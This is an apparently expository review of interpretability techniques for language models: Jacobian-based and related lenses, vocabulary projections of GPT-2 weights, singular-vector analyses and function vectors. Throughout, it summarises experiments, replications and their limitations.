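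The swaps failed more often in another test, which replaced a word in the prompt itself, such as *France* with *China*, and asked for a capital, a language or a continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and doubling the swap strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures involved words that the J-lens had detected only weakly before the swap, so a strong reading is better evidence of what the model uses than a weak one.

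Even a clear reading can be irrelevant to the task. When Claude read passages in Spanish, *Spanish* appeared in the J-lens lists at similar rates whatever the task was. Swapping *Spanish* for *French* changed Claude's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when the question asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but the same swap didn't stop Claude from continuing the passage in Spanish. The test used only eight passages, but the result was almost the same in all of them.

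The J-lens can also miss information that the model uses. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in the right places, which requires some record of how many characters it had written, but the J-lens lists contained essentially no numbers. When the researchers instead asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lists, and swapping them changed the answer. If information is missing from the lists, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

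### Replications on Qwen and Gemma

Nanda's team had an advance draft of the paper and reproduced its main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They used 25 prompts and left out the first four tokens of each because the hidden states there had unusually large norms.

On some Qwen prompts, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate, whereas in Claude's middle layers swapping the intermediate worked much better. Nanda considered the possibility that a model never works out the intermediate as a separate step. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might instead combine a general direction for French things with one for capitals. Swapping *France* and swapping *Paris* should then work about equally well. The Claude results count against this explanation, but it remains possible for those Qwen prompts.

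A separate open-source replication on two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 2 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, reproduced five of the paper's six main findings, most clearly in the largest model. This result and the earlier appearance of *Texas* in J-lens lists on Gemma-3-4B make it unlikely that the lens works only on Claude or only on very large models.

### GPT-2

The independent experimenter who ran the filler-token check was comparing the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium (355 million). At the remaining layer, the median ranks were almost equal, 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens. A faulty implementation is unlikely to be the cause, because the code reproduced the logit lens exactly with the identity matrix, and its derivatives matched those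 measured by nudging the model directly.

These scores are median ranks for the model's own top next token. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens's median ranks were in the thousands, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. The J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting Claude's next token, so the GPT-2 result agrees with the original paper on this test. Gurnee and colleagues regard the poor prediction as a feature, because the lens isn't meant to anticipate the output.

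The second test is a stronger challenge to the J-lens because it scored the lenses on the tokens one to five places further on, which a lens built from effects on later positions should predict relatively well. The J-lens was worse at every distance. In GPT-2 small the gap was 8 to 9 nats, a factor of several thousand in probability. In GPT-2 medium it grew with distance, from 5.0 to 7.3 nats.

The experimenter took this growth as a sign that larger models don't help. However, every gap was smaller in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, so any trend with size slightly favours the J-lens, though two models may be too few to show one. In GPT-2 small, the gap hardly changes with distance. This may mean that the J-lens puts far too much probability on a few wrong tokens, rather than that it misses information about particular later words. Ranks would have helped to distinguish between these two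 explanations.

Too little fitting data is probably not the explanation, because a lens fit on 150 sequences gave essentially the same result as the first, which was fit on 30. The choice of positions mattered much more. Leaving out the first 16 tokens of each sequence improved the J-lens's average median rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408. The logit lens still did better at every layer, but the twentyfold improvement shows that the original average mostly reflected those early positions. On Claude, leaving out early tokens made no meaningful difference.

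Model size could matter more. The smallest model in the successful replications has 1.5 billion parameters, four times as many as GPT-2 medium, and small models may do too little multi-step reasoning to have many intermediates. GPT-2 is also one of the models on which the logit lens works best, so a correction has less room to improve the results. Neither GPT-2 test measured whether the J-lens finds known intermediates, the task on which it did well elsewhere. GPT-2 probably can't answer most of the multi-step questions, but the typo prompts would be a fair test because they require no reasoning.

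### The R-lens and the early layers

In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, J-lens lists were mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues give two possible reasons. Those layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words, or they may contain it in a form the J-lens can't read, since the average Jacobian has to cover the whole distance to the end of the model.

The R-lens is an attempt to reduce errors that build up over that distance. It leaves the model's computation alone and changes three rules in the backward pass:

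- Lengthening a vector makes no difference after normalisation, so the true derivative along the vector's own direction is zero. The R-lens treats the divisor as a constant, which keeps that component.
- Many feed-forward layers use a function called SiLU, which multiplies a number $x$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $x$. At $x = -2$ the factor is 0.12 and the output is −0.24, but the derivative is −0.09. The R-lens uses the factor, 0.12, in place of the derivative.
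- Those layers then multiply two branches together. If both branches grow by 1%, the product grows by about 2%, so the derivative counts the input's contribution twice. The R-lens halves it.

With these rules, multiplying a feed-forward layer's coefficients by its input gives the layer's actual output, which isn't true of ordinary derivatives. The R-lens's coefficients therefore don't measure the effects of tiny changes, and if the R-lens works better than the J-lens, Nanda's explanation can't be complete.

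The R-lens team compared the lenses on five kinds of prompt like those in the original paper, scoring each lens by the share of intermediates in its top ten, averaged over layers. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest ordinary model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its feed-forward weights for each token). It was better in every other model, and its advantage grew with model size, reaching its largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of matched lenses for eight models, makes the comparison easy to repeat.

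Some of the gains were at very early layers. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed *Japan* at the word *sushi* at layer 2, and the J-lens showed it at layer 14. At *Verona*, the R-lens ranked *Italy* first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. As a lens-free check, the team trained classifiers on the hidden states to distinguish ten related concepts, and recorded the first layer at which the classifiers were almost perfect. The R-lens's readings started closer to that layer than the J-lens's.

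These results are good evidence that the early layers of the larger models contain some information that the J-lens misses. But *Italy* is information about *Verona*, the word just read, so finding it at layer 5 doesn't show that the model has begun a chain of reasoning.

It is less clear whether the model uses these early concepts. On 30 multi-step questions, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept from the first half of the layers reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction, except in two smaller mixture-of-experts models. But the first half includes layers where the J-lens already works, so the effect may not come from the earlier layers where it is noisy.

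Claude's processing does seem to change about a third of the way through the model. Gurnee and colleagues fed it blends of two country names and measured, without any lens, which country the hidden state resembled. The state changed gradually with the blend in the early layers, but from about layer 38 it switched sharply from one country to the other. Claude's early layers may therefore contain readable words but process them differently from the later layers. Testing the R-lens on the same blends would help connect the two findings.

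### When averaging fails

An average Jacobian needn't resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. Ostrow and colleagues work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the strength of its effect in the J-lens is a product of three factors:

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The first factor, $a$, is the average size of the effect on the final states. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is high when the effect is similar at every later position, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ is high when the effect is similar across different texts.

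Suppose a direction in the toy model raises *dog* by 3 in half of all texts and lowers it by 3 in the other half. Its effect has an average magnitude of 3 but a context coherence of 0, so the J-lens doesn't show it. The lens does show a direction that raises *cat* by 1 in every text, with a strength of 1, because this weaker effect is consistent.

The formula predicts that the J-lens will favour lasting information, such as a document's topic, over information that changes with each word, such as part of speech. It also predicts failures for concepts whose use depends on instructions in the prompt, such as Ostrow and colleagues' example of a prompt saying that today is opposite day. This might also explain why Zahedi and colleagues could rarely change an antonym or a French translation by swapping the input word along its J-lens direction, although copying the whole hidden state usually worked.

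Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers that learned to track simple random processes. They varied the size and consistency of each hidden variable's effect, and the J-lens generally ranked the variables in the predicted order. The results for context coherence were noisier, and the transformers treated the least consistent variable more consistently than the theory predicted. Nobody yet knows how well the three factors predict what a J-lens misses in a large model. The theory also suggests weighting later positions by a wave instead of equally, to pick up effects that alternate from token to token, and this variant worked in the toy models.

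Yan and colleagues found a different weakness in the plain average. In Qwen3-8B, a small share of position pairs accounted for most of the total effect, so many of the averaged pairs add little except noise. They refitted the lens using only the strongest pairs and counted how many combinations of layer and position had the intermediate in the top ten on the six prompt sets.

| Position pairs in the average | Hits per prompt |
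|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.0 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 |
| Same position only | 17.1 |
| Later positions only | 15.0 |

Keeping the strongest 10–20% helped on average, but the count fell slightly on multi-step facts. The last two rows also fit poorly with Nanda's view that most of the J-lens's advantage comes from later positions, since the same-position version kept most of the hits. But Nanda's comparison concerns whether a concept appears at any layer in Claude, while this one counts how widely it appears in a much smaller model.

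### Concepts that a list of tokens can't show

The J-lens has one vector for each token, so it can name a concept in full only if the vocabulary has a single token for it. For *photosynthesis*, its closest output on Claude was *phot*. In a transcript about blackmail, it showed *black* and *ext*, and the reader had to guess the rest.

The concepts a J-lens can show therefore depend on the tokenizer. Qwen has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including 什么意思 ("what meaning"). A J-lens on a model without such tokens could not have shown this phrase. Nanda's team found this token and three similar ones in J-lens lists after ambiguous text, such as a crossword clue or the first line of a poem. Subtracting their directions made the model worse at identifying what kind of text it was reading. These results are preliminary, and subtracting a direction can damage a model in other ways.

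The template lens avoids the problem because it builds a direction for any word from passages that lead up to it. On 126 multi-step prompts, the J-lens's success fell sharply as the intermediate grew from one token to four, while the template lens's stayed roughly constant. But the researchers had to choose the template lens's vocabulary of about 12,700 words in advance, and a few irrelevant words kept appearing near the top until they removed them.

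*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) uses the token list as clues to longer concepts. On a question about the boundary of a black hole, the J-lens on Llama 3.1 8B ranked *black* eighth. The paper's method, Concept Lens, gives the model the original prompt and a first token such as *black*, and has the model complete the token into possible concepts. It then places each candidate in a fixed piece of text, computes a direction from the hidden states that follow the candidate, and compares that direction with the hidden state under study.

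They tested it on 2,400 prompts and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The right concept reached the top ten in 36.6% of cases with J-lens clues and 54.5% with R-lens clues, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. This is further support, from a different team, for the R-lens's advantage. Most of the failures came from the guessing step, since the right concept reached the top ten in 80–99% of cases when the researchers added it to the candidates. The model sees the prompt while guessing, so a hit shows that the concept fits the hidden state, which is a weaker result than finding it from the hidden state alone.

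Even with longer phrases, a list wouldn't show how its concepts are related. *Dog*, *bite* and *man* could mean that a dog bit a man or that a man bit a dog. Gurnee and colleagues call this treating the model's contents as a bag of concepts, and think the model probably has further structure that the J-lens can't show.

A word in the J-lens output can also stand for its whole category. After Claude had read only *shark* in a list of 80 animals, the J-lens showed *whale*, *fish* and *submarine*. After a few more animals, nearly all 80 were in the top 25 at some layer, including ones Claude hadn't reached yet. *Whale* in the output may therefore reflect animals in general rather than a thought about whales.

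Some lists make no sense even in the middle layers, where the J-lens works best. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these come from noise in the averaging, from concepts without a single-token name, or from real content they failed to recognise. They consider such lists exceptions but haven't measured how often they occur.

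## GPT-2's weights read as words

A token list projected from weights doesn't come from a particular prompt, so there is no prediction to compare it with. Researchers have mostly checked these lists by looking for a theme in the words, and in GPT-2 they find one more often than in lists from random vectors. A theme is decent evidence of what a weight vector writes to the residual stream, but weaker evidence of what the vector does in the running model.

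### What one value vector contributes

A feed-forward layer contains thousands of units known as neurons. Each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how strongly it responds to the input $x$, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to that response:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x\cdot k_i)$$

In GPT-2, $f$ is GELU, a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into numbers close to zero. The result, $m_i$, is the neuron's activation. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so it has about 37,000 value vectors.

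Geva and colleagues worked out how one value vector would change the prediction if the model stopped right after adding it:

$$p(w \mid x + m_i v_i) \;\propto\; p(w \mid x)\; e^{\,m_i\,(e_w\cdot v_i)}$$

Here $e_w$ is the row for token $w$ in the output matrix. Ranking tokens by their scores $e_w\cdot v_i$ gives the neuron's token list. In the toy model, the value vector (−1, 2) scores 2 for *dog* and −1 for *cat*. With an activation of 1, adding this vector multiplies the odds of *dog* against *cat* by $e^3$, about 20. With an activation of 0.1, the token list is the same, but adding the vector multiplies the odds by only 1.35.

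The formula leaves out GPT-2's normalisation. As a check, Geva and colleagues normalised each value vector before projecting it and compared the top 30 tokens with those from the unnormalised vector. On average, the two lists shared 64.5% of the tokens that appeared in either, or roughly 23 of the 30 tokens in each list.

### How often people find a theme

The annotators, graduate students in natural language processing, judged 120 value vectors from GPT-2, ten from each layer, and 160 from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each vector, they read the top 30 tokens, looked for patterns shared by at least four of them, and marked which tokens belonged to each pattern. One GPT-2 list included *drinks*, *coffee*, *tea*, *soda* and *burgers*. For comparison, they judged lists from ten random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones, and from the complete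 outputs of feed-forward layers.

| Source of the list | Tokens that fit a pattern, GPT-2 | Tokens that fit a pattern, WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Complete layer outputs | 11.8% | 19.7% |
| Complete layer outputs, counting function words and punctuation as a pattern | 46% | 39.4% |

These are shares of tokens, so 36.7% does not mean that about a third of GPT-2's value vectors are interpretable. The annotators found an average of 1.1 patterns per value vector in GPT-2 and about 0.5 per random vector.

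People seem to find themes easily in random lists, though not the same kinds of themes as in lists from value vectors. In WikiLM, every pattern in the random lists was a group of names, which make up much of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, patterns of meaning covered 24.9% of the tokens from value vectors and 4% of those from random vectors, a much wider gap than in the overall figures. However, the baseline used only ten random vectors, and the paper doesn't report whether the annotators knew which lists were random.

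Geva and colleagues think their figures are too low, because the annotators had to recognise rare words and word fragments without any context. Annotating each vector took 8.5 minutes on average. But annotators can also be too generous, because a broad theme will match some words by accident. In the paper's worked example from WikiLM, the pattern "positions/directions" includes *ahead*, *north*, *upstream*, *Then* and *Pre*.

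A layer adds its complete output to the residual stream, and apart from function words and punctuation, that output was less readable than a random vector. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the ten most active neurons typically supplied only about 5% of a layer's total, measured by activation times vector length. Even a correct reading of one neuron therefore covers very little of what the layer adds.

An intervention provides the best evidence that the lists are related to function. Geva and colleagues searched the lists of the 24-layer GPT-2 for words such as *safe* and *thank*, and picked ten value vectors by hand in under five minutes. They then fixed the activations of the corresponding neurons at 3. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. When they instead used ten vectors chosen at random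 from those whose lists an automatic scorer rated as non-toxic, the share fell only to 52.7%. The difference suggests that the drop depended on the words in the lists and didn't come simply from forcing ten neurons on. But all ten hand-picked vectors were in layer 14 or later, so the experiment doesn't test lists from early layers.

### The sign of the activation

A negative activation subtracts the value vector, which reverses its token list. GELU never returns less than about −0.17, so this effect is usually small in GPT-2, but Geva and colleagues sometimes found neurons with negative activations among the ten that contributed most.

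Most recent models use gated layers, where a neuron multiplies two responses to the input:

$$m_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)$$

The first factor, the gate, is either positive or slightly negative. The second can be any number, so the activation can be large and positive or large and negative. If we flip the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$, the two minus signs cancel and the model behaves the same, but the neuron's token list is reversed. We therefore can't tell from $v_i$ alone which end of the list to read. We also need to know the activation's sign when the neuron is strongly active.

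*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes *John* on two unrelated prompts, one about who wrote a Gospel and one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list. Someone who read only the top of that list would miss *John*. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention *John* either.

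Such neurons may be common. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3% of their range. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, treats the two signs of a neuron as separate "poles" and argues that about 90% of poles have one main job. By this standard, a neuron can count as clean even if it has two unrelated jobs, one for each sign.

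### Attention heads have to be read whole

An attention head multiplies the state at each position by a value matrix $W_V$, which reduces it to a short vector (64 numbers in GPT-2). It takes a weighted average of these vectors over the positions it attends to, then multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$ to get a full-length vector for the residual stream. There is no non-linear function between the two matrices, so only their product affects the output. For any invertible matrix $M$,

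$$(W_V M)(M^{-1}W_O) = W_V W_O$$

If a head in the toy model has an output matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), *cat* tops the first row's list and *dog* tops the second's. If we then mix the two rows by a 45-degree rotation and undo the rotation in $W_V$, the rows become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The head computes exactly what it did before, but *cat* and *dog* now tie at the top of the first list, and *fish*, which topped neither list before, ties with *dog* at the top of the second.

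Feed-forward neurons don't have this freedom, because the function $f$ acts on each neuron separately, and mixing two neurons before $f$ gives a different result from mixing them afterwards. A single neuron is therefore a definite part of the model, while a single row of $W_O$ is one of infinitely many equivalent choices.

Dar and colleagues projected the product from both sides, which gives every pair of tokens a score:

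$$\text{score}(i,j) = e_i^\top\, W_V W_O\, e_j$$

A high score means attending to token $i$ directly raises the logit of token $j$. In GPT-2 medium, a head in layer 21 pairs *Marsh* with *Marshall* and *McC* with *McCain*, and one in layer 20 pairs *on* with *behalf*. A head in layer 19 pairs a word's first letter with its ending, such as *G* with *vernment*.

These examples show what a readable head looks like but not how common such heads are, because Dar and colleagues picked a few of the model's 384 heads by hand. For some lists, they also left out pairs of identical tokens or kept only tokens that occur in a collection of film reviews. Their feed-forward examples came from the roughly 5% of neurons whose key and value lists shared at least 15% of their top 100 tokens.

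The systematic tests used no annotators. A neuron's key and value lists overlapped more than randomly paired lists did, and so did the lists for matching columns of $W_V$ and rows of $W_O$. The second result doesn't show that individual rows are meaningful, because in a head that simply copies what it reads, $W_O$ could be the transpose of $W_V$, and the columns and rows would then match after any rotation.

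Another test compared BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. Separately trained models use different coordinates, and matching their layers by raw weights gave results that looked random. Projecting the weights into the vocabulary first tended to match each layer with the layer at the same depth in the other model, so the projections evidently preserve something about what a layer does. But the comparison used scores for the whole vocabulary, so the match could come partly from how strongly each layer favours common or rare tokens, and it is only weak evidence about the few highest-scoring words.

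Dar and colleagues also trained the last three layers of the smallest GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then projected the change in each weight vector. Many of the resulting word lists contained words such as *amazing*, *masterpiece* and *incompetence*. This worked for the weights that read from the residual stream but failed for value vectors and $W_O$, which write to it. They call this curious, because projection into output words should suit the writing weights best. It may have failed for those weights because the retrained model ended in a classifier instead of the unembedding, so its last layers no longer had to write in directions that stand for words.

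### Which matrix to project with

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so there is only one matrix to project with. In a model with separate matrices, the unembedding is the natural choice for weights that write to the residual stream. For keys and other weights that read from the stream, the embedding makes sense in the first layer, where the stream contains little besides the input tokens. Deeper in the model, the stream mixes input, intermediate results and predictions, so neither matrix is clearly right.

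For reading weights, there is also a choice between the transpose of the matrix and its pseudo-inverse. Take a key vector (1.5, 1) in the toy model:

| Token | Embedding | Score with the transpose | Score with the pseudo-inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| fish | (−1, 0) | −1.5 | −0.75 |

Both columns correctly describe the same key. The transpose gives the neuron's response to each token's embedding, which is strongest for *cat*. The pseudo-inverse finds weights that reproduce the neuron's response when applied to a hidden state's token scores. Since the score for *fish* is always the negative of the score for *cat*, the pseudo-inverse splits the weight between them, and *dog* comes first.

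Dar and colleagues measured how much of a vector's information remains when only its largest vocabulary entries are kept. They projected pairs of random vectors into GPT-2 medium's vocabulary, kept the 1,000 largest entries of each and checked how well these reproduced the original dot products. The similarity was 0.83 with the transpose and 0.10 with the pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse did better when they kept many more entries. In GPT-2 large, its results were erratic but seemed better than the transpose's for most numbers of entries kept.

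### Singular vectors

In 2022, a team at an AI safety company tried out published code for projecting weights and concluded that the showcased results were cherry-picked, because most single neurons gave no coherent list. The team looked instead at the main directions of a whole weight matrix. A singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, a_i b_i^\top$$

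With inputs as rows, as in the attention formulas above, each part takes the input's component along $a_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $s_i$ and outputs the result along $b_i$. The $a_i$ are at right angles to one another, as are the $b_i$. The parts with the largest singular values have the largest effect. For an attention head, the team decomposed the product $W_V W_O$, so the arbitrary matrix $M$ does not affect the result.

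They then projected singular vectors into GPT-2's vocabulary. In one head in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium, the top tokens for different vectors were about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. To measure how common such themes were, they labelled 40 vectors from the input weights of each feed-forward layer, 960 in total, and counted a vector as interpretable if about 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. They reported that about 70–80% of the top 50 vectors in the later layers were highly interpretable, while most in the early layers were not.

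The labelling took about six hours, or roughly 22 seconds per vector, compared with 8.5 minutes in the study by Geva and colleagues. The team reports that lists from random matrices showed no themes, but there is no labelled count to compare with the 70–80%. Geva and colleagues' annotators did find themes in random lists, so the true baseline is probably above zero.

The team also had GPT-3 label the first 30 vectors of each feed-forward layer in three sizes of GPT-2. The interpretable share rose from 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones. When labelling by hand, the team usually rejected the first singular vector because it listed only very common or very rare tokens, but GPT-3's labels showed no drop in interpretability there. The prompt may have led GPT-3 to count a list of filler as a concept, because one of its worked examples was a list of common words and punctuation, including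 *the*, *and* and a comma, with the answer that most of these words are prepositions. GPT-3 also tended to invent themes for incoherent lists, and a second prompt that checked its answers only partly corrected this.

Replacing the singular vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$ with $-a_i$ and $-b_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged, so the top and bottom of each list are interchangeable, as they are for a gated neuron. Both ends can be readable, and in one head, for example, the team found a list with words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other.

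If two singular values are equal, we can also rotate the two pairs of vectors together and get another valid decomposition. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the toy attention head would then be no more correct than (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). When the values are merely close, a small change to the weights can rotate the vectors by a large angle, roughly the size of the change divided by the gap between the values. After a reader raised this problem, the team replotted the singular values of one head and found them reasonably well spaced, which is reassuring for that head. Where values are close, only the plane that the vectors span is well defined, and the word list for either vector is partly arbitrary.

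Singular vectors must also be at right angles to each other, though related concepts in the model needn't be. A head in GPT-2 has at most 64 singular vectors with non-zero singular values, however many concepts it handles.

As a causal test, the team subtracted single parts $s_i a_i b_i^\top$ from one head. On a prompt that called for the word *fire*, removing the vector whose list related to fire lowered that word's log-probability much more than removing other vectors did, while removing a vector associated with ice raised it. The lists therefore predicted the direction of the effect, at least in this late layer. But removing one vector rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

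Later work uses the same decomposition. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits individual heads and feed-forward layers into singular directions and tests them on standard tasks, such as identifying who receives something in a sentence. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) proposes replacing trained interpretability tools with singular vectors of feed-forward weights. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) compared the singular values of trained models with those expected of random matrices and found that both the largest and the smallest values differed. The corresponding vectors overlapped with directions in which the models' activations vary, so a survey of only the top 30 or 50 vectors can miss structure that the model has learned.

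### The output matrix itself

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) decomposes the unembedding and lists the top 20 tokens for each of its first 30 singular vectors. No layer follows the unembedding, so each list shows which tokens' logits rise most when the final normalised state moves along the corresponding direction.

In Gemma-2-2B, the first vector gives English words spelled with the long s (ſ), which printers used before the nineteenth century. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several vectors give mostly Korean characters. In GPT-OSS-120B, the first vector gives punctuation and function words, and a later one gives software terms such as *Arguments* and *Dependencies*.

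To measure how coherent the lists are, Miyashita averages the cosine between the unembedding rows of the listed tokens. The mean is 0.39 for Gemma, 0.25 for Qwen and 0.14 for GPT-OSS. But tokens make the top of a list because their rows point partly in the same direction, which raises the score whether or not the tokens share a meaning. Comparing these scores with those of lists from random directions would be fairer.

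An offset shared by all the rows has no effect on predictions, but it would change both the singular vectors and the cosines. Gemma's first singular value is 410 and its second is 107. A large offset would produce such a gap, so it may explain part of the difference between the models.

Miyashita infers from the long-s words that Gemma's training text contained many old documents. Those words have their own tokens, so whoever built the tokenizer probably used some old text. But rows for tokens that rarely appear in training can end up close together, because training pushes them all in much the same direction. The tight cluster might instead mean that these words were rare in Gemma's training text.

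### From a readable list to a function

Suppose a neuron in a middle layer writes *Texas*, and later layers use it to produce *Austin*. Projecting the neuron's value vector correctly ranks *Texas* first, but the neuron's main effect on the output is to make *Austin* more likely, and *Austin* may rank much lower. The projection covers only the direct path from the value vector to the unembedding, so it leaves out more computation for neurons in earlier layers.

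Weights can also have a clear function when their word list is unreadable. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* describes a model trained so that its feed-forward units respond clearly to specific things. 78% of the signals feeding those units were clear detectors, but only about half decoded to a category of words, even through a tuned lens. Those without a readable list mostly represented abstract concepts.

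The J-lens can include some of the missing computation, the average effect of later layers, by multiplying a value vector by the average Jacobian for its layer before applying the unembedding ($W_U J_\ell v_i$). Shone and Dunlap used such readings on open models and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result concerns what a neuron contributes on one occasion, so the same neuron can still respond to many unrelated inputs, as the *John* neuron does.

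They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the model. This can be reconciled with the evidence that representations drift between layers and that the logit lens works only in late layers. The middle layers can share a set of directions with one another but not with the unembedding, and a raw projection would then fail at all of them in the same way.

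Even a correct reading of a neuron may explain little of a particular answer. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally stood for related concepts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the blogger inneratom-ai measured what share of its neurons a model must keep active on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

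A token list also leaves out when a neuron fires. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe them in ordinary language, then tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' activity. A judge model given only a description was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages that activate the neuron, though random text is an easy comparison. In a second, more demanding test, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. A list of words from a value vector provides no predictions to test in this way.

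Projections may still be useful for finding neurons worth testing. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons partly from J-lens readings and steered open models by adding the neurons' value vectors to the residual stream. This worked about as well as trained steering methods. As detectors of harmful text, the chosen neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than trained classifiers. Shone and Dunlap also used automated descriptions and the passages that activated each neuron most to make their selection, so it is unclear from these results how much the token lists contributed. One could measure that contribution by choosing neurons from their token lists alone and comparing them with random neurons from the same layers.

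## Function vectors, erased writes and confidence neurons: effects that token lists miss

A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. Researchers compute it by averaging a model's internal activity over prompts that contain worked examples of the task. Adding the vector to a hidden state can make the model do the task on a prompt with no examples. Some function vectors have sensible token lists and others have nonsensical ones, but the list is a poor guide to how well the vector works.

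### Readable and unreadable function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built theirs from attention heads. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lists of example pairs (a word and its opposite, for instance) followed by a new word to complete. For each task, they averaged every head's output over such prompts. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the model could no longer work out the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. Ten heads did the most to restore the right answer across tasks. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

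$$v_t = \sum_{j \in \text{top heads}} \bar a_j^{\,t}$$

When the prompt contained no examples, adding these vectors at layer 9 of 28 raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. The same method raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples.

The table shows each vector's top tokens under the logit lens. To test whether the token list captures what makes a vector work, Todd and colleagues searched for a new vector whose token probabilities matched the original's, either for the top 100 tokens or for all 50,000, and used it in place of the original. The last two columns show the results.

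| Task | Top tokens | Accuracy with the vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong | 48% | 5% | 40% |
| Capitalise a word | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter | 71% | 6% | 52% |
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris | 83% | 58% | 29% |
| English to French | fragments such as *masc* and *embr* | 45% | 5% | 42% |
| Present to past tense | received, changed, killed | 20% | 4% | 7% |
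| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets | 47% | 23% | 27% |

Most of the lists show the right kind of output. But the French vector, whose list consists of fragments, worked more than twice as often as the past-tense vector, whose list is clear. With the French vector added, GPT-J completed *The word "daily" means* with *tous les jours*.

The French vector rebuilt from all the token scores worked almost as well as the original, so the vocabulary projection did contain the relevant information, but it was spread over thousands of small scores instead of appearing in the top words. Oddly, for capitals, matching more tokens made the rebuilt vector worse. The two figures for capitals varied widely between runs. The final normalisation also discards a vector's length, so a rebuilt vector can produce the right token list and still be too long or too short to work properly.

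A function vector's token list can show at most the type of answer, because the same vector has to produce *Paris* for France and *Tokyo* for Japan. The vectors also lost most of their effect when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers, which suggests that the model finds the answer in the layers between an earlier insertion and the output.

### Steering without a readable answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared function vectors with the logit lens on 12 tasks, ranging from antonyms and capitals to spelling a word backwards, with eight phrasings of each task. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Nadaf computed the vectors more simply, as the average hidden state on inputs with worked examples minus the average on inputs without them.

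A steering attempt succeeded if the answer appeared in the next few tokens the model generated, usually five. The lens succeeded if the answer's first token was in its top ten. Nadaf applied the lens to prompts without examples or steering, and used the best layer for each method. Both methods exceeded 10% accuracy in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, only steering did in ten, only the lens did in three, and neither did in one.

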